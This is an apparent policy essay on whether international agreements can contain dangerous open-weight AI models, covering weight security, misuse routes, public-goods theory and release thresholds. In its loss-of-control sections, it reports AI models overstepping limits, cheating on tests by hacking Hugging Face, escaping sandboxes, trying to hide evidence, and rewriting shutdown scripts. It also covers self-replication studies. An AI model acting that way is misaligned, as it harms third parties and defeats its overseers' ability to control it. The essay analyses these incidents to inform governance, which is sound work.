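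The duty would have to bind governments as well as companies. RAND warns that developers find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil. A government could take a model from one of its own companies and deny that anyone had released it.

### Can inspectors check security without weakening it?

Inspection creates its own risks. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on foreign inspectors at the site, but RAND's recommendations for SL4 include keeping third parties away from sensitive systems and banning devices near the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access. If inspectors took a copy of a model away for testing, thieves could target the inspectors' computers instead of the developer's. Even without a copy, inspectors could learn valuable methods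 or find the weakest defences.

Inspectors could reduce these risks by staying away from the weights. They could count chips, examine access logs, and watch the developer's staff carry out a simulated theft that the inspectors chose at short notice. They could test what a model can do by sending it questions through a connection that returns only answers.

Another possibility is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it. It might let inspectors run an agreed test on a model without anyone being able to copy the weights. RAND thought in mid-2024 that the technology could greatly improve security in the near term but wasn't ready for everyday use. Rival governments would also have to trust the chips, which might be difficult if one of them had made the hardware.

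### Making leaks a crime

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. This came from one person familiar with the commerce ministry's meetings with AI companies in mid-2026. It was unclear whether this would ever happen, and two other people said the wider restrictions under discussion might apply only to future models.

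In October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports that exporters must already register certain technology transfers while the final rules are pending. If the registration requirement covers weights supplied to foreign customers, Chinese officials will have at least a partial list of who holds copies.

Harsh penalties might deter an employee from selling weights, but they would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service. If accidental leaks were a national security offence, a company that discovered one would have a strong reason to hide it, which would leave other countries less time to prepare. An agreement could weaken that incentive by requiring lighter penalties for developers that report a leak promptly.

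## Do misuse and loss of control escape an agreement by different routes?

A criminal group can't train a frontier model, so it has to wait for somebody to release or leak one, or get past the safeguards on a hosted one, whereas a powerful government can train its own. A model can also escape its developer's control before anyone outside the company knows it exists. The route an agreement most needs to close therefore depends on which of these harms its members fear most.

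### Amodei's argument

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never asked for a ban, and that a ban would do nothing about the two dangers that worry him most.

Amodei mainly worries that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He considers it irrelevant whether the weights of such a model are public. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

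His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems and pursue goals nobody intended. He thinks open weights may well raise the risk, because developers give up control of the model. But a ban on American companies would miss would-be attackers, who are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses.

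Amodei proposes three other measures. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two mainly target the training route and the third the release route. He says the tests would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would need to agree to them. He thinks it might, at least for biological weapons, because preventing those is in China's interest too.

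Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, so readers should judge the argument on its merits. One weakness is that it groups misuse with alignment problems, although a misaligned model can do harm even if nobody releases it.

### Misuse by individuals and groups

How capable a model must be to enable an attack depends on what the attacker already has. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can supply much of the skill and knowledge and save some time, but it can't supply a laboratory or a disciplined group of people. The same model might therefore be useless to one group and decisive for another.

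Hacking takes place on computers, so a model can do most of the work itself. With a biological weapon, the model mainly gives advice, and somebody still has to get the materials and carry out the procedures.

A single copy of a model is often enough for misuse, since it can answer all the questions of someone planning a biological attack or build an exploit that works against many victims. Limits on chips therefore do little to prevent misuse once the weights are public.

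Misuse doesn't require public weights. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious groups, some associated with states, already use AI tools in cyber operations. But the developer of a closed model can at least close the accounts it catches being misused.

Public weights are nearly sufficient for hacking. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks without its developer's help, and an unmodified Kimi K3 attempted offensive operations.

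Nobody has shown that open-weight models are sufficient for a biological attack. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This confirms that refusals are easy to remove. It doesn't show whether the answer was correct, whether a novice could have followed it, or whether it added anything to the published literature. Amodei is mostly concerned about later models, which might make it quick to turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would still take years.

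MacCarthy objects that people can use fine-tuning or distillation to strip the safeguards from closed models too. That is true, but the developer can withdraw a fine-tuning service, and a distilled model is usually weaker than the original.

A better objection is that open weights also help defenders, as they helped Hugging Face in July. Many technology companies made this case in an open letter, and Amodei answered that the opposite seemed at least as likely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites early polling of experts that tends to support his view, at least for hacking in the short term. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to cover all of them and may not trust unreliable AI tools near important systems.

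The misuse half of Amodei's argument is therefore fairly well supported. There is direct evidence that public weights make hacking cheaper and harder to stop, though less evidence about how much damage has followed.

His remedy is harder to defend. He wants testing to decide whether a given open-weight model is too risky, but tests are much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. The same paper quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer with uncertain test results can still withdraw a closed model later, but it can't recall weights it has published.

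### States that want power

A state that wants military superiority needs a better model than its rivals have and enough chips to run it on a large scale. It can train the model itself or order one of its companies to hand over an unreleased one. Downloading an open-weight model gives it no lead, because its rivals can download the same file. If anything, a state that lets its companies publish their best models gives away an advantage. Amodei seems right about this, although the argument rests on reasoning about incentives, and there is little public evidence of what any government has trained in secret.

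Amodei treats repression together with military superiority, but repression is different. A government that wants to watch its own citizens needs a model that can read and sort a great many messages, not one better than the United States has, and its citizens have no comparable way to defend themselves.

It may not need many chips either. Suppose a security ministry used Kimi K3 to read 1,000 tokens a day, or several hundred words, from each of ten million people. That is 10¹⁰ tokens a day. Each token takes K3 about 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and at the speed assumed earlier for training, an H100 performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day:

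chips needed = (10¹⁰ × 2.1 × 10¹¹) ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 24

By a rough estimate, a single copy of K3 on 25 H100s could just about do the job. The ministry would also have to collect the messages and employ people to act on the findings, and analysing video would take far more computing. But the estimate suggests that chip controls strict enough to keep a government out of the race for military superiority might not stop it from automating surveillance.

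Public weights therefore matter a good deal to a government without an AI industry. It could rent a hosted model instead, but the company might refuse the work, or its own government might order it to stop. Neither can block the use of a downloaded model. Amodei's claim that openness is irrelevant fits China, which can train its own models, much better than it fits smaller authoritarian states.

### Models that broke out before release

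Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction, and others think it implausible. According to Bengio and colleagues, the systems must be capable of undermining human control and have a tendency to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity.

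Public weights are not one of the three conditions. Leading developers may well be the first to meet all three, because they have the most capable models, give them access to powerful computers, and sometimes switch off safeguards to see what the models can do.

Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a hacking test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI later found that its models had also used four accounts on four other services.

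The unreleased model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release. A ban on publishing weights wouldn't have affected it, and neither would chip controls on non-parties, since OpenAI is an American company. No outsider had acquired a dangerous capability. The model caused the damage while OpenAI still held the only authorised copies of the weights.

Other testers had similar trouble. From 25 to 28 July, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". Its incident report, quoted by Willison (2026), found 19 such instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. All 19 were unsuccessful, and none is known to have caused harm. According to MacCarthy, one of the agents, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into an open source project and then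 to hide the evidence. A closed Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, went further during a test by an outside company and altered another firm's internal systems.

After July, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and introduced automated monitors (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The monitors were designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they had to pause the run.

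On 20 September, another OpenAI model got onto the live internet while training on a search task, though it was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with software tools. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed.

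OpenAI had also just disclosed that, over the summer, its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expects to need further pauses. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI had delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" when OpenAI weighed this against unauthorised behaviour (quoted in Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

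These incidents are strong evidence that a developer can temporarily lose control of an unreleased model, but much weaker evidence that anyone could lose control permanently. People regained control in each case, and OpenAI concluded that the models in the July intrusion were fixated on passing their test, with no sign of any wider aim. Human mistakes also contributed. Meta's model, for instance, got online because the testing company had misconfigured the environment.

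Still, because of the incidents, part of what Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 is out of date. They judged that AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks and often couldn't get past unexpected obstacles. Uren reports that in July, Hugging Face had to reconstruct an attack made up of tens of thousands of automated actions.

An agreement that covers only release and non-parties would not address this danger. It would also need rules for developers' internal work, such as how they isolate a model under test, who monitors it and who has the authority to stop it.

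### Copies that nobody can switch off

OpenAI could end both incidents on its side because it controlled the computers. But anyone can run an open-weight model as an agent, connect it to the internet, give it money and leave it unsupervised.

Bengio and colleagues note that somebody could instruct an AI system to undermine human control out of malice or because they think humans should have less control over AI. People emotionally attached to AI systems might also want to free them from restrictions. A developer that keeps its weights private can try to detect and block such users. If the weights are public, the developer can't block them, so a few determined people are enough to direct a system against human control.

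Public weights also remove an obstacle to self-replication, in which an AI system sets up copies of itself on other computers. A closed model would first have to get its own weights out of a guarded data centre, whereas an open-weight model can download them. A closed model that couldn't extract its own weights could also download an open-weight model and run copies of that instead, if doing so were useful to it.

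The evidence on replication comes mostly from laboratories. Bengio and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* describes a more recent study in which researchers told models to copy themselves to other servers by hacking them. Some succeeded, and also copied the software they needed to keep working. An outside security expert thought this was probably the first demonstration of its kind, but didn't find it especially alarming. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call self-replication "a pressing reality", though they point out that earlier studies mainly tested models told to replicate, which reveals little about whether a model would do it unprompted.

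To survive for long, the copies would also need computers, and someone has to pay for those. Kimi K3 is among the largest open-weight models ever released, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting an H800, which has as much memory as an H100, one copy would cost:

25 chips × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $438,000 a year

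A model that fits on two chips would cost about $35,000 a year to run. A self-sustaining population of AI systems would have to earn that for each copy or take over other people's machines. The owner of 25 linked chips would probably notice a takeover and could switch the chips off. Smaller models would be easier to hide but are less capable, and this protection will weaken as they improve.

Kimi K3 has already broken out of one test, though not dramatically. In August, The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reported that the security firm Frontier Security had accidentally left the internet connection open while testing K3's defensive skills. K3 found the connection, downloaded the answers and used them. Frontier ran the test itself with free software from AISI, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

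The K3 test shows that an open-weight model can take the same kind of shortcut as the closed ones did. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that the lack of guardrails made K3 "a very good hacking model," but the incident doesn't show that, because K3 didn't hack anything. UK AISI / CAISI had already found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models. OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt its prototype after the July intrusion, but Moonshot can't do that to K3. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment* reports the researchers' warning that hostile groups could use the model, which would make the incident more harmful.

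The same flaw could soon appear in other downloadable models. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a newer version of the model that altered another firm's systems. MacCarthy notes that the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models, and argues that publishing a model's weights is no reason to skip testing it.

On present evidence, the danger of losing control appears first in closed models and reaches open-weight ones some months later. By then, developers have had time to find out how such models misbehave, and defenders have stronger models than the ones that might escape. This delay is some comfort, but only if defenders use it. A release also greatly increases the number of people who can make a serious mistake. Scher and colleagues warn that if a released model could do catastrophic harm on its own, governments would have to control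 inference.

### Matching risks to routes

In the table, "evidence" marks a claim supported by tests, known costs or actual incidents, and "argument" marks one that rests mainly on reasoning. The last column covers harm that can happen without either route, from closed models whose developers are inside the agreement.

| Risk | Training route | Release route, including leaks | Closed models inside the agreement |
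|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking by individuals and groups | Too expensive for almost any group (evidence) | Main route, and one copy can be enough (evidence) | Customers sometimes get past safeguards, but the developer can cut them off (evidence) |
| Biological attacks by individuals and groups | Too expensive for almost any group (evidence) | Probably the main route once models are capable enough (argument) | As for hacking, though the attacker also needs materials and a laboratory (argument) |
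| Loss of control | A developer outside the agreement could lose control of its own model (argument) | Nobody can recall the copies (evidence), and some might sustain themselves (argument) | Models have broken out before release (evidence), and one might do so permanently (argument) |
| Military superiority | Main route, possibly in secret (argument) | Little advantage, because rivals get the same file (argument) | A member's government could use its own companies' models (argument) |
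| Repression | Open only to states that can train good models (argument) | Main route for governments without an AI industry (argument) | A company could refuse a foreign government more easily than its own (argument) |

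## How many states must take part to close each route?

An agreement to keep a dangerous model's weights from becoming public needs every state whose developers could publish them, but there are only a few such states. After a release, an agreement needs nearly every state, though each one that joins reduces the harm a little. The requirements differ because the states' efforts combine differently in each case, a subject economists have studied as part of the theory of public goods.

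### Weakest links, sums and best shots

A public good is a benefit that people can enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it, such as clean air. Many people therefore leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) observed that economists had traditionally treated the supply of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions, and described two other possibilities. The smallest contribution sets the supply under the weakest-link rule, and the largest sets it under the best-shot rule. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with a city's defences. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' total effort or on the height of its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

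Scott Barrett, who studies international cooperation, applied these rules to states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the disease can spread again from any country that fails to eliminate it. Inventing a vaccine is a best-shot good. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines, and people use them worldwide. Cutting greenhouse gases follows the sum rule, because it doesn't matter where the cuts happen. Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?*, adds "mutual restraint", in which states provide a benefit by not doing something. AI Impacts (2016) reproduces a table from the book that lists nuclear non-proliferation as an example and describes enforcement as challenging.

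Published weights are a best-shot good, because one developer's release supplies the whole world. Preventing a release is therefore a weakest-link problem, in which one state that allows publication undoes everyone else's restraint. Preventing public leaks is also a weakest-link problem, but the states that must take part include every state where somebody holds a copy of the weights.

Training is more complicated because the effect of one state staying out depends on the danger. MIRI argues that a single reckless project outside the agreement is enough to cause disaster if the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control. If the danger is misuse, a state that trains a model and keeps the weights to itself adds only one new holder. Chip controls can hold back many other states, so the agreement needs the states that can already train the model and those that make the chips.

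*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the weakest-link rule more broadly. It suggests basic safety measures and monitoring everywhere that people develop or deploy AI, because unsafe development in one place could endanger everyone. An agreement to prevent a release can cover fewer states, since a state where people only use models has no new weights to publish. Blomquist and colleagues also think that most risks may originate in a handful of countries.

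Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in experiments where people contributed in turn. Free-riding is less tempting when your own failure ruins the result. A developer state that trusts the others to hold back knows that its own release would end the arrangement, so it has less reason to free-ride.

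But a state that expects somebody else to publish gains nothing by holding back. In Varian's model, many levels of cooperation can be stable, from none to full, and the member with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the upper limit. For releases, that member may be a state that profits from publishing, so the limit could be very low. Varian also finds that if members act in turn and can see what the others did, only the best stable outcome remains. That is a reason for a leading developer state to commit publicly before it asks others to do the same.

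### Five developer states

Suppose five states have companies that could train a model with some dangerous capability. Each state has a 0.9 chance of getting through a given period without one of its companies publishing the weights. If the five act independently, containment holds with this probability:

chance that nobody releases = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Suppose four of the states sign a strict agreement and each raises its chance of refraining to 0.99, while the fifth stays outside and has only a 0.5 chance. The table shows the result, and how it changes if the fifth state joins.

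| States | Calculation | Chance that nobody releases |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9 | 0.9⁵ | 0.59 |
| Four at 0.99 and one at 0.5 | 0.99⁴ × 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Five at 0.99 | 0.99⁵ | 0.95 |
| Five at 0.99, plus 150 that cannot train the model | 0.99⁵ × 1¹⁵⁰ | 0.95 |

The four members can't make up for the outsider by being more careful. Even if they were certain never to release anything, the chance of containment would be only 0.5. Persuading the outsider to join would raise the chance from 0.48 to 0.95.

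Only states whose developers can train the model, or improve a published one to the same capability, can release something new. The other 150 states cannot do either, so adding them to the agreement would not prevent any releases. They might still be useful members, for instance because they make parts for chips or might become developer states later.

This differs from the usual theory of climate agreements. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) explains that in models with identical countries, only the number of signatories matters, not which countries they are. For a release, the number of signatories is a poor guide to whether an agreement would work. An agreement with 154 members would still fail about half the time if the missing state were the outsider in this example.

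The example also differs slightly from a strict weakest-link problem. Under that rule, five states at 0.9 would give 0.9, whereas here each additional developer state lowers the probability of containment. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) uses the term "weaker link" for cases between the minimum and the sum. A larger group therefore needs more reliable members. To keep containment at 0.95, each of five states needs a probability of 0.99, but each of 20 would need about 0.997. The same arithmetic applies within a state. A government with ten companies that could publish the model reaches 0.99 only if each company's chance of refraining is about 0.999.

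The chance of avoiding a release also falls over time. If the period in the example is a year, five states at 0.99 have an 86% chance of going three years without a release, and five states at 0.9 have a 21% chance.

All of this assumes that the states' decisions are independent, which is probably too pessimistic. Releases may cluster, as they did after DeepSeek-R1, leaving more periods with no releases. At the extreme, if all five states would release in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of containment would be 0.9 instead of 0.59.

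### Bringing in the last state

Because the last developer state matters so much, the others could justify offering it a great deal. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known precedent. Barrett explains that amendments in 1990 compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying, while countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did much worse. Barrett attributes this to Kyoto's limits applying only to the 38 wealthiest countries, which let more than 150 others free-ride, according to *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly's (2009) review of his book.

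Anomaly thinks Barrett's explanation is incomplete, because the ozone-damaging chemicals also had cheap and effective substitutes and fossil fuels did not. Open-weight models could also lack a good substitute. A state that relies on publishing weights to win users for its companies, or on downloading them for its own services, will want something comparable in return for giving this up, such as guaranteed access to hosted models.

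An agreement among five states has one advantage over both treaties. Barrett argues that small groups are easier to hold together because their threats are more believable. When many countries supply a public good, they are unlikely to punish one defector by supplying less of it, because that would hurt all the others too. However, developer states could not sensibly punish a release by publishing dangerous weights of their own. They would need some other penalty, such as trade restrictions, and it would have to deter the release because no penalty can recall published weights.

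Weakest-link agreements can come close to failing even when the benefits are enormous. Barrett cites estimates that eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million more than controlling it and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The campaign still only narrowly succeeded, partly because of lucky political developments. It needed every country where the disease survived to take part, including some at war. An agreement on open-weight release needs far fewer countries, but some of them are rivals.

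### After the weights are public

Once anyone can download the model, preventing misuse follows the sum rule. Imagine that every state is the source of an equal amount of misuse, and that half of them find a way to cut theirs by 80%. The total then falls by 40%:

reduction = share of misuse in participating states × cut in those states = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

The states that stay out do not cancel this reduction. It would rise to 80% if the remaining half joined, so each new member adds to it, however many others stay out.

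Participation reduces misuse less if some of the misuse moves to countries that stayed out. Users might rent chips there, or a hosting company might set up there. Barrett describes a similar effect in pollution, where strict rules in one country make it more profitable to pollute in another. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight" by AI developers. If a quarter of the prevented misuse moved abroad, the 40% reduction would shrink to 30%.

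Some states are riskier than others, so an agreement could reduce misuse substantially without including every state. If ten states accounted for 70% of the misuse, an 80% cut in those ten would reduce the total by 56%. Only about 30 countries host public cloud centres with AI chips, so a few dozen governments might also be able to supervise most use of a model as large as Kimi K3. That would work only for a while, because smaller models keep catching up with older large ones and attackers have a reason to move to states outside the agreement.

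The sum rule is also less reassuring for biological attacks. Barrett classifies defence against them as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others. Suppose each of 190 states had a 0.1% chance per year that somebody there would start a pandemic with the help of a downloaded model. The table shows the chance of at least one such attack in a year, and how much it falls when states cut their own risk by 80%.

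| States that cut their risk by 80% | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Half | 11% |
| All | 4% |

Partial participation still helps here, because each state accounts for only a small part of the danger. But an 11% yearly chance of a pandemic would be intolerable, so the participating states would have strong reasons to press the rest to join. The agreement would then need almost universal membership, and it would have to cover what people do with model files they already have.

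### Adding up the routes

An agreement that leaves out one developer state can still buy time. How much depends on how fast the capability would escape by the other routes. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives each route a constant rate and assumes that the routes are independent. The rates then add up, and the expected wait is one divided by their total:

expected wait in years = 1 ÷ (training rate + release rate + leak rate)

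A rate of 0.8 per year means that escapes by that route would happen 0.8 times a year on average. The chance of at least one in the first year is then 55%, not 80%.

The next table uses two invented sets of yearly rates. In the first, several developers could already publish the model but hardly anyone outside the agreement could train it, so the rates are 0.05 for training, 0.80 for release and 0.15 for leaks. In the second, training has become easy for outsiders, so the rates are 0.80 for training, 0.15 for release and 0.05 for leaks. The rates in each set add up to 1, so the expected wait without an agreement is one year in both cases.

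| Routes the agreement closes | Expected wait if release is the fastest route | Expected wait if training is the fastest route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 1 year |
| Training | 1.05 years | 5 years |
| Release | 5 years | 1.2 years |
| Leaks | 1.2 years | 1.05 years |
| Release and leaks | 20 years | 1.25 years |
| Training and release | 6.7 years | 20 years |

In the first case, an agreement that controls chips perfectly but ignores release gains less than three weeks. In the second, a perfect ban on release gains only about two months. Which route matters more depends on the capability and on who is trying to get it. The training rate is practically zero for a criminal group, but it may be the highest of the three for a rich state with thousands of chips.

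A duty to protect weights is much more useful alongside a ban on release, because closing a slow route gains more time once the fast one is closed. With the first set of rates, preventing leaks gains about two months if developers can still publish weights, but 15 years if they can't.

The same calculation shows which members matter most. Suppose the release rate of 0.80 comes from one state that is keen to publish, at 0.60, and four cautious ones, at 0.05 each. The expected wait rises from 1 year to 1.25 years if the four cautious states stop releasing, and to 2.5 years if only the keen one stops.

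Escape can also come sooner than the expected wait. If the expected wait is five years, the chance of escape is 18% in the first year and 63% within five years.

The assumption of constant rates is doubtful. Open-weight developers have been catching up with closed models within months, so the chance of an open-weight release is low just after a capability appears and then rises quickly. The rate at which outsiders train a model should also rise as training gets cheaper. Commey also assumes the routes are independent, which rules out shocks that affect several at once, such as an efficiency breakthrough that helps outsiders train a model and open-weight developers catch up.

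Closing one route may also speed up another. In Commey's model, each actor chooses how hard to pursue a capability, and the equations imply that actors try harder when the capability would otherwise take longer to arrive. If a ban on release led more states to train their own models and raised the training rate from 0.05 to 0.15, the expected wait under the ban would be 3.3 years instead of 5. More states would also be able to release a model, so an agreement on release works better if it includes some control over chips.

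### Why the group of developer states grows

For now, few states can train leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. A chart by Dror Poleg, which runs to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models. These figures are only a rough guide to which states an agreement on a particular capability would need, because notable models are not necessarily dangerous.

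For each capability, the group grows as the capability ages. Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also let the richest developers build better models with the money they already spend, which the paper calls the performance effect. The newest capabilities therefore tend to start with a few developers while older ones spread.

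Estimates differ widely on how fast the computing needed for a given capability falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates that all imply a fall of about three- to fourfold a year. But the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the most efficient models from 2023 to 2025 and finds a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year. It forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two- and 200-fold. The higher figures include improvements made after the main training run, which the older data mostly left out. They may also partly reflect distillation from stronger models.

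The choice of estimate makes a big difference. Suppose a capability first appears in a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. At the speed assumed earlier, a state with 1,000 H100s can do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so the requirement has to fall about 32-fold before the state can train such a model within a year:

years until then = log(32) ÷ log(yearly fall)

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Years until 1,000 H100s are enough |
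|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.0 |
| 3-fold | 3.2 |
| 20-fold | 1.2 |
| 200-fold | 0.7 |

An agreement that needed five members at the start might therefore need many more within a few years, or even one. Limits on training have to change as well. Epoch AI points out that any fixed limit will apply to a growing number of models unless regulators raise it. Raising it makes sense for a rule about frontier models, but regulators would have to lower it for a rule about one dangerous capability.

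The supply of chips should grow more slowly outside the coalition. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. If even Huawei struggles, smaller countries are unlikely to build an independent chip industry soon. Most new developer states would have to rely on better algorithms or on chips bought from others.

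States could also start from weights that others have published. For example, a team with too few chips to train DeepSeek-V3 could have used its weights to build something like R1. A model that is harmless when published can therefore increase the number of states able to produce a dangerous one. An agreement that bans only the release of models known to be dangerous would not prevent this. Its members would also need to consider what a well-equipped team could turn each model into.

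Finally, the coalition can lose members. MIRI's draft requires a state that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, but the state's researchers would keep their knowledge. MIRI also warns that every non-party adds to the work of monitoring, even if it never trains anything dangerous, and that this burden is heaviest early on, when there are many non-parties and few members to share it. A future developer state is probably easiest to recruit before it has a company with a model to publish, when it would give up very little by joining.

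## Could a few developer states restrict release instead of a universal agreement?

The few states whose companies can train a dangerous model could agree to keep its weights private without waiting for the rest of the world. Researchers have proposed most of the rules they would need, and DeepSeek has drafted similar ones for its own models. But the United States and China, the two states that matter most, have announced nothing that limits release. An agreement would also be fragile, because a developer gains most from publishing weights when its rivals don't, and one newcomer can defeat the agreement's purpose by publishing its own.

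### What the agreement would contain

The agreement would need a threshold of dangerous capability above which developers may not freely publish weights. DeepSeek posted a detailed example on 3 December 2026, a policy that sorts each new model into one of three tiers (*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). DeepSeek would compare the model with the best open-weight model and with leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

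| Tier | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Standard checks, including tests without filters |
| L2 | At least level with the best open-weight model, but behind leading closed ones | Also a red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least level with leading closed models | Also a documented safety margin below the red line |

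A red line is a level of risk that the company treats as unacceptable. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December. The document may therefore not be in force, but it shows how a company that favours open weights might limit their release.

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have already published. Once anyone publishes a model with a dangerous capability, slightly weaker models fall into L1, and DeepSeek can release them after standard checks. If states adopted the same tiers, their agreement would loosen after each such release. This would help to hold the group together, because members would not lose customers by withholding models similar to those people can already download. But it would also let the danger grow with each release.

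A fixed threshold would avoid this. For example, the parties could forbid the release of any model that can build the most powerful kind of exploit for at least five of ExploitBench's 41 Chrome flaws. They would have to replace the flaws regularly, because developers could train models on the old ones.

Developers would also have to test each model in the form an attacker could use. DeepSeek planned to switch off the filters on its own service for such tests. When Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

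Attackers can retrain a model as well, so the agreement should require the kind of worst-case fine-tuning that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss. Even that could miss a lot of the capability that retraining can add, given how much Moonshot improved K3's hacking with further training. The threshold needs a wide margin for capabilities a well-equipped state could add later.

Staged access would give testers more time. A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service, then let vetted researchers download it, and publish the weights only if nobody found a serious danger. Özcan and colleagues suggest learning from biomedical databases such as UK Biobank, which share sensitive data only with approved researchers and require them to keep it secure. They also suggest sandboxes, where researchers can experiment with a model without getting its weights. A sandbox is safer for the most dangerous models,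 since a downloaded copy can leak, as LLaMA did.

An agreement could also require developers to wait between launching a model and releasing its weights, as Moonshot did for 11 days with K3, and let governments extend the wait.

States could also require websites that distribute models to check that a model has passed its tests before accepting it. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China that China blocks Hugging Face, yet 41% of the models downloaded from the site come from Chinese companies. Hugging Face is based in New York, so an American rule would affect Chinese developers too. A developer could still post an untested model on its own website, but the model would attract fewer users if cloud companies also had to refuse it.

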